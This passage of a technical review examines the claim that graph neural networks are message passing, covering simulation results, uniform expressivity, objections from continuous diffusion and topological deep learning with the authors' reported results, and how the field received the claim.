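Extra rounds of messages can also reduce the number of links needed. One example is DSS, Bevilacqua and colleagues' network with shared information, which can be weakly simulated. Veličković's version needs 90 links between copies for the 6-cycle. Jogl and colleagues instead add one more copy of the original graph and link each of its nodes to the corresponding node in every subgraph. That takes 36 links plus the original graph's six edges. For a molecule of 151 atoms, the links between copies fall from about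 1.7 million to 22,801, but each layer then takes three rounds of messages. Jogl and colleagues found no model for which weak simulation greatly increased time or memory, but they could not rule out that one exists.

### Tests on molecules

Jogl and colleagues also tested whether the simulated models predict as well as the originals. They used ten molecular datasets and three original models: DS (which processes subgraphs separately), DSS, and CW Networks (which treat nodes, edges and rings as units). They ran two standard networks, GIN and the older graph convolutional network (GCN), on the transformed graphs. They tuned each model separately and tested the best version ten times. The table shows the share of datasets on which the transformed-graph model beat the original.

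| Original model | GIN on transformed graphs | GCN on transformed graphs |
|---|---|---|
| DS | 60% | 30% |
| DSS | 60% | 30% |
| CW Networks | 50% | 30% |

60% of ten datasets is only six wins, so the GIN results show rough parity. GCN did worse, possibly because the theoretical guarantee applies to networks that match the WL test, which GCN generally does not. Individual scores were also better in some comparisons and worse in others. On ZINC, a set of 12,000 molecules, GIN on transformed graphs had a lower error than DS (0.143 against 0.161) but a higher one than DSS (0.149 against 0.105).

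The synthetic CSL test, a set of regular graphs in ten classes, measures expressive power more directly. Plain GIN scored 10%, no better than guessing. All three original models scored 100%, as did GIN on each kind of transformed graph. The models that scored 100% separated these graphs equally well, even though their results on molecules differed.

Speed varied even more. Training for 100 epochs on ZINC took 286 seconds for the simulated CW Network and 3,259 for the original, but the simulated DSS took about 54% longer than the original DSS. Jogl and colleagues suggest that a bug or outdated software may have slowed the original CW Network, so the elevenfold gain is weak evidence about the speed of message passing itself.

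### One network for graphs of every size

Many universality results allow a different network for each maximum graph size. Rosenbluth and colleagues call this non-uniform expressive power. Uniform expressive power requires one fixed network to approximate a function on graphs of all sizes, so a finite look-up table is not enough.

Rosenbluth and colleagues compare GPS, a graph Transformer that runs self-attention alongside message passing, with a message passing network that has a virtual node (their name for a master node). Both models share information across the whole graph, but they prove that neither can uniformly approximate every function. For example, if P ≠ NP, neither can decide for all graphs whether three colours are enough to give adjacent nodes different colours, even with positional encodings that take polynomial time to compute. This limits Veličković's claim about "any function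 of interest" for a fixed network, but the same limit applies to any polynomial-time model, not just message passing.

Rosenbluth and colleagues prove that GPS networks and networks with a virtual node cannot replace each other. A network with a virtual node can compute n², the square of the number of nodes. Each node sends a 1, the virtual node adds them up and returns n to every node, and the final sum over all nodes is n². Self-attention computes weighted averages, which do not grow with the size of the graph, so no GPS network can approximate n² for all n, even with bounded positional encodings. The researchers also construct a function that GPS computes exactly but no network with a virtual node can approximate for every graph size.

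Both models are still message passing in Veličković's sense. Self-attention fits Equation 1 if each node v sends every node u its vector multiplied by a weight, along with the weight itself. The aggregation ⊕ sums the weighted vectors and the weights separately, and φ divides the first sum by the second. This works if φ can be any function, but a small neural network of the usual kind can approximate the division only over a limited range. Two models can therefore share a formula even though neither can replace the other in practice with a fixed set of parameters.

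This is compatible with an earlier result by Chen Cai and colleagues, which shows that a network with a virtual node can approximate self-attention. Their constructions need either very wide layers or a number of layers that grows with the graph, so they belong to the non-uniform setting.

The difference also appeared when Rosenbluth and colleagues trained both models to predict n² on 100,000 random graphs with 10 to 50 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 200. The virtual-node network remained accurate, while GPS's error rose quickly beyond 50 nodes. On the function that favours GPS, both models got worse on larger graphs, but the virtual-node network's error grew about twice as fast. Neither approach was clearly better across six standard datasets.

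### Separating graphs and learning from them

Simulation has since become a tool for studying generalisation, meaning how well a trained network performs on new graphs. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, with Jogl among the co-authors, start from the Tree Mover's Distance. This measures how different two graphs are by comparing the trees that the WL test traces out around their nodes. For a model ζ that message passing can strongly simulate (here ζ names a model, not a number of rounds), they define a new distance by transforming both graphs first:

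ζ-TMD(G, H) = TMD(R(G), R(H))

They use it to derive an upper limit on test error. The limit rises with the complexity of the network and with the distance between the training and test graphs. A transformation can add complexity by enlarging the graph or giving nodes more neighbours, and it can increase the distance by revealing differences between training and test graphs that are unrelated to the task. In their experiments the limit was on the order of 10,000, although an error rate cannot exceed 1, so it can indicate which changes might hurt but not by how much.

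An experiment by Maskey and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They labelled random graphs by whether the combined number of triangles and 4-cycles was above or below the median. All their models scored above 99% on the training graphs. On new graphs from the set where every pair of nodes has the same chance of sharing an edge, plain message passing scored 84.9%. Adding counts of triangles and 4-cycles raised this to 97.9%, while counting cycles of up to seven nodes gave 96.6%. The most expressive model, a local folklore 2-GNN, which computes on pairs of nodes, scored 84.5%. By their ranking, it can separate every pair of graphs that the network with the 4-cycle counts can, but its accuracy was more than 13 percentage points lower.

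## Objections and replies from the field

### Information that flows continuously

In his 2022 essay for The Gradient, Michael Bronstein puts Veličković, who provided comments on the essay, at one end of a range of opinions for casting every GNN as message passing, and the 2021 forecasts at the other for their call to go beyond it. He considers the question "somewhat semantic". In a broad sense, he writes, any computation on a digital computer is message passing. GNN researchers use the term more narrowly, for sending information from one node to another in discrete steps. Bronstein argues that physics-inspired models don't fit this narrower definition, because their nodes influence one another at every instant.

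Heat spreading through a graph is a simple example. Each node's value changes at a rate that depends on how far its neighbours' values differ from its own:

dx_u/dt = Σ (x_v − x_u), with v running over N(u)

For the path a–b–c with values 1, 2 and 5, the starting rates are 1, 2 and −3. A computer usually solves such equations in small steps. A step of length 0.1 gives 1.1, 2.2 and 4.7. This step is an ordinary round of Equation 1, with x_v − x_u as the message, a sum as the aggregation, and an update that adds a tenth of the sum to the old value. Bronstein concedes that once a computer discretises the equations, the result passes messages. He and his colleagues had already interpreted attentional GNNs as numerical solutions of a diffusion equation, with one layer per time step.

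After one discrete step, a does not yet depend on c, but in the exact solution of the continuous process it does at any time after the start. That solution is x(t) = e^(−tL) x(0), where L is the graph's Laplacian, and at t = 1 the value of a includes about 0.16 times the starting value of c. Bronstein gives the corresponding example in continuous space, where the solution is a weighted average with bell-shaped weights. The formula includes the neighbours' influence, and he says no actual message passing happens. He adds that analogue electronics or optical hardware might one day run such models without discrete steps, and suggests "spatial coupling" or "information propagation" as better names.

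Veličković can answer even the closed-form case when the domain is a graph. He treats multiplication by a square matrix as message passing along its nonzero entries, and every entry of e^(−tL) is positive if the graph is connected. The exact solution is therefore one round of message passing on the complete graph, with weights computed beforehand. This reply doesn't extend to a surface with infinitely many points, or to a circuit whose voltages settle without rounds. But Veličković's claim is about which functions on graphs pairwise messages can express, so computing the same function by a different physical process does not refute it.

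Bronstein's better argument is that a new description can be worth having even if Equation 1 covers every model it describes. He warns against dressing up old models in "fancy mathematical formalism", and admits that one could call his own group's sheaf diffusion a special case of message passing. (A sheaf gives each node its own vector space and each edge linear maps between them.) He defends the approach because it helped his group prove that ordinary diffusion can keep different classes of nodes apart in the long run only if neighbours tend to belong to the same class, and that a suitable sheaf removes this restriction.

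### Bonds that share an atom and a ring

The most detailed technical criticism of Veličković's claim has come from topological deep learning, which builds networks on groups of nodes as well as single nodes. Researchers in this field call nodes, edges and larger groups "cells" and give each cell a rank. In a molecule, atoms have rank 0, bonds rank 1 and rings rank 2. Cells can be neighbours in several ways. For example, two bonds may share an atom or belong to the same ring. A typical network combines the messages from each kind of neighbour separately and then merges the results.

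Papillon, Bernárdez and colleagues (2024), in *TopoTune*, agree that all topological networks are message passing architectures by definition, but object that Veličković did not specify how to design ordinary GNNs that reproduce them. The objection is partly fair, because he gives the nodes and edges of the modified graph but not the message functions. He also links each group only to its own members, whereas topological networks also link bonds to bonds.

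Mustafa Hajij and colleagues filled part of this gap in 2023 with the augmented Hasse graph, which has one node per cell and a link wherever two cells are neighbours of any kind. They showed that a GNN on this graph is equivalent to a topological network if the topological network uses the same message function for all ranks and all kinds of neighbour, and combines messages across kinds with the same operation it uses within each kind.

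Papillon and colleagues argue that too much information is lost under these conditions, because the graph discards every cell's rank and the reason for each link. For example, two bonds in a molecule may share both an atom and a ring. The augmented Hasse graph represents both relations as a single link, and the GNN applies the same weights to it as to every other link. They accept that such a GNN may distinguish structures just as well, but call it "inherently a very different computation".

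In a ring of six carbon atoms, each bond shares the ring with the other five bonds and an atom with two of them. If we consider only the links between bonds, the augmented Hasse graph loses this difference. It gives each bond five links that look alike, although two represent both a shared atom and the shared ring, and three represent only the shared ring.

Veličković's tags for added nodes and edges already provide a remedy. Suppose each link between two bonds has one tag for whether they share an atom and another for whether they share a ring. The message function ψ can then use one slot for bonds that share an atom and another for bonds that share the ring. If every bond has the feature 1, the two links with both tags contribute (1, 1) each and the three with only the ring tag contribute (0, 1) each, so the sum is (2, 5). A network that handles the two relations separately gets the same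 totals, and φ can merge them in the same way. Message passing on the tagged graph therefore reproduces the layer in one round. For this, ψ must take edge features as input, as it does in Jogl and colleagues' simulations.

The objection is right about a GNN that ignores tags, but not about message passing on a modified graph in general. Papillon and colleagues' remedy also fits Veličković's scheme. They build a separate graph for each kind of neighbour, run a network on each, and merge each cell's vectors after every layer. This is close to his construction with several linked copies of a graph. They point out that the separate networks could be Transformers or spectral convolutions instead of message passing networks, but Veličković counts both as message passing on a fully connected graph.

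Papillon and colleagues tested whether separate graphs improve predictions by rebuilding two existing models, CW Networks (CWN) and SCCN, a network for structures made of triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues. The table shows percentage accuracy on two sets of molecules, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Model | Dataset | Original | Rebuilt, separate graphs | Rebuilt, one graph |
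|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCCN | MUTAG | 70.6 ± 5.9 | 82.1 ± 4.7 | 69.8 ± 4.9 |
| SCCN | NCI1 | 76.6 ± 1.8 | 75.6 ± 1.3 | 74.6 ± 1.8 |
| CWN | MUTAG | 80.4 ± 1.8 | 84.3 ± 8.2 | 81.7 ± 5.3 |
| CWN | NCI1 | 73.9 ± 1.9 | 73.9 ± 1.1 | 75.1 ± 0.8 |

Using separate graphs instead of a single graph improved SCCN's result on MUTAG by more than 12 points, while CWN did slightly better on NCI1 with the single graph. Across both models and all seven datasets, separate graphs had the higher average in eight of the 14 comparisons and the single graph in six, often by less than a standard deviation. The clearest gain came in another comparison, on the ZINC molecules, where the best model with separate graphs had an error of 0.19, compared with 0.31 ± 0.01 for the best GNN on one graph.

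These experiments don't settle the argument, because the single graph had no tags. The models on one graph were also smaller, sometimes half the size, so some of the gain from using separate graphs may have come from extra parameters. A fair test of Veličković's reply would compare separate graphs with one tagged graph, using networks of equal size.

### Doing without message passing layers

A more practical objection is that message passing between cells takes too much effort and computation for what it achieves. In *HOPSE*, Carrasco, Bernardez and colleagues (2025) count the orders in which information can travel between ranks. With atoms, bonds and rings there are 6, or 54 if cells of the same rank may also exchange messages. A designer has to choose among them, and every layer then takes time to run.

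HOPSE instead handles the structure before training. It splits the structure into one graph per kind of neighbour, as Papillon and colleagues do, and computes encodings that describe each cell's place in each graph. During training, small neural networks process each cell's encodings and original features without passing information between cells. A last step combines the results for all the cells into one prediction.

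HOPSE-M, the version that uses an encoding based on random walks, does some message passing in advance. Each step of the walk moves probability from nodes to their neighbours, which is a round of message passing with fixed weights, provided that every node starts with its own label. A three-step random walk from a node of a triangle ends where it started with probability 1/4. On the 6-cycle the probability is 0, so this number alone separates the two standard test graphs. HOPSE-G gets its encodings from a pretrained GNN that passes messages, and Carrasco and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this version is not completely free of message passing.

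In Veličković's terms, HOPSE is an extreme form of feature augmentation. Its trained part is Equation 1 with empty neighbourhoods, so only φ is applied, followed by a summary that a master node could compute. Message passing can therefore express the model, as Veličković claims, but only in a trivial sense, because preprocessing has already encoded the structure. HOPSE is better evidence against his practical suggestion that expressive models usually rely on message passing anyway.

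Carrasco and colleagues report large savings in training time. On NCI1, HOPSE-G took 130 ± 22 seconds to train, against 904 ± 180 for Papillon and colleagues' model on triangle-based structures. Accuracy was about the same, at 77.7% ± 1.4 and 76.9% ± 1.5. These times leave out preprocessing, which took HOPSE-G at least 104 seconds on this dataset. Including it cuts the advantage on a single run from about sevenfold to less than fourfold, although later runs can reuse the encodings. HOPSE-M scales worse because some of its encodings require eigenvectors, whose computation time grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

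An ordinary attentional GNN on the plain molecular graph also did well on NCI1 once it had encodings, with its score rising from 75.0% ± 1.0 to 77.9% ± 1.0. Much of the benefit there seems to come from the features, whichever network processes them. On ZINC, the same GNN had an error of 0.39 ± 0.02 with encodings, while HOPSE-G with rings as cells reached 0.21 ± 0.01. Papillon and colleagues' model did better, at 0.19 ± 0.01, so message passing between cells still had a small advantage on that task.

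The most striking results are on MANTRA, a collection of more than 43,000 surfaces made of triangles. One task is to predict whether a surface is orientable, meaning that it has a consistent side all the way across. HOPSE-M had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 89.2 ± 0.2 out of 100. SCCNN, another network that passes messages between cells, scored 86.3 ± 1.2, and Papillon and colleagues' model scored 76.6 ± 1.7. GIN scored 56.3 ± 0.5 on the plain graph and 82.5 ± 0.8 with encodings. HOPSE-G scored 62.2 ± 1.0, so dropping the layers helps only if the encodings capture the right property.

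### Surfaces that messages between cells confuse

A theoretical result also gives reason to doubt that adding nodes for groups is enough. Higher-order message passing is the standard framework for sending messages between cells. In *Topological Blindspots* (2025), Eitan, Gelberg and colleagues, including Bronstein and Haggai Maron, prove that it can fail to distinguish structures that differ in diameter, orientability, planarity (whether the structure fits in a plane) or homology, which describes holes of each dimension.

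The proof uses coverings. One structure covers another if we can wrap it onto the other so that the surroundings of every cell match exactly. Eitan and colleagues show that higher-order message passing must give the same output for two structures if they have the same number of nodes and a single structure covers every connected piece of both. The 6-cycle and the two triangles are a one-dimensional case, because the 6-cycle covers itself and also covers each triangle by wrapping around it twice.

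For surfaces, they compare a cylinder with a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist. If both have a loop of length p, a cylinder with a loop of length 2p covers each. It wraps twice around the short cylinder, and twice around the Möbius strip with a twist. The network can't distinguish the short cylinder from the Möbius strip, although only the cylinder is orientable.

The theorem doesn't contradict the results on MANTRA, where SCCNN predicted orientability fairly well, because it proves only that the method fails on some pairs of surfaces. But it limits what Veličković's substructure nodes can achieve. Every edge and face here already has its own node, linked to its neighbours, and the method still can't tell the two surfaces apart. His argument that a substructure node can compute any order-independent function of its members doesn't help, because the members have matching vectors in both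 surfaces.

The repair, however, uses two techniques from elsewhere in Veličković's classification, both of which he translates into message passing. Eitan and colleagues first add the equivariant layers of Maron and colleagues, which gives a network that can separate any two different structures but is impractical at full size. Their scalable version, SMCN, instead processes many marked copies of the graph of cells, as subgraph networks do.

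SMCN can distinguish the cylinder from the Möbius strip by using the edges that belong to only one face. These edges form two loops of length p on the cylinder and one loop of length 2p on the Möbius strip. With p = 3, the problem reduces to distinguishing two triangles from a 6-cycle, which subgraph networks can do but plain message passing can't.

In a test on pairs of structures made from doughnut-shaped surfaces, SMCN separated every pair, while higher-order message passing separated none. Eitan and colleagues also had models predict a form of diameter for molecules whose rings were treated as cells. SMCN was right 92.8% ± 0.5 of the time, against 67.9% ± 12.3 for a higher-order message-passing network they designed for the task. On the ZINC chemistry task, SMCN's gain over other expressive models was small. Its error was 0.060 ± 0.004, against 0.063 ± 0.001 for the best version of Subgraphormer,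 which passes messages on a product of graphs. SMCN's running time grows faster than the number of cells, which rules out very large structures.

### How the field received the argument

In February 2024 Veličković and 21 other researchers published *Position Paper* (Papamarkou, Birdal et al.), on open problems in topological deep learning. They consider networks that discover higher-order structure during training, and write that it is unclear whether such structure might be equivalent to message propagation "in the spirit of Veličković". Even if it is, they add, analysing the structure could help explain what a network does.

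The same paper warns that relying solely on graphs can omit useful higher-order information when data have an inherent geometry, and cites a 2023 work by Veličković as an example of such reliance. Papamarkou and colleagues also note that a model should treat a sphere the same way however one divides its surface into triangles, a property they call "perhaps not impossible" but quite challenging to express with graphs. Veličković is one of the paper's 22 authors and may not agree with every sentence in it. Even if he does, he need not retract his claim, since a graph may be able to express a computation and still be an inconvenient way to think about it.

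Close colleagues have supported Veličković's view of Transformers. Bronstein counts Transformers as GNNs in his essay, and in 2025 Chaitanya Joshi treated them as message passing on a complete graph. Joshi had been on the teaching team of the Cambridge course that led to Veličković's paper, so he did not arrive at the idea independently.

The phrase "beyond message passing", which Veličković wanted to retire, is still in use. Tönshoff and colleagues gave a 2023 paper the subtitle "Graph Learning Beyond Message Passing", and *From Message-Passing to Linearized Graph Sequence Models* (2026) cites that paper. A paper from February 2026 is called *Beyond Message Passing: A Symbolic Alternative for Expressive and Interpretable Graph Learning*. The clearest sign that anyone adopted "augmented message passing" is the AMP class of Jogl and colleagues, who narrowed the term's meaning. The usual name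 in topological deep learning is "higher-order message passing", which keeps "message passing", as Veličković wanted, but adds "higher-order", which he had doubts about.

*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) describes the models much as Veličković does. It starts from the message passing layer and explains many later architectures as changes to its propagation, its aggregation or the graph itself. *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* (2026) defines a message passing network more narrowly, as one that aggregates over a node's neighbours in the graph G. If G has to be the input graph, then "beyond message passing", the phrase Veličković objects to, is accurate even for a model that only adds a master node.
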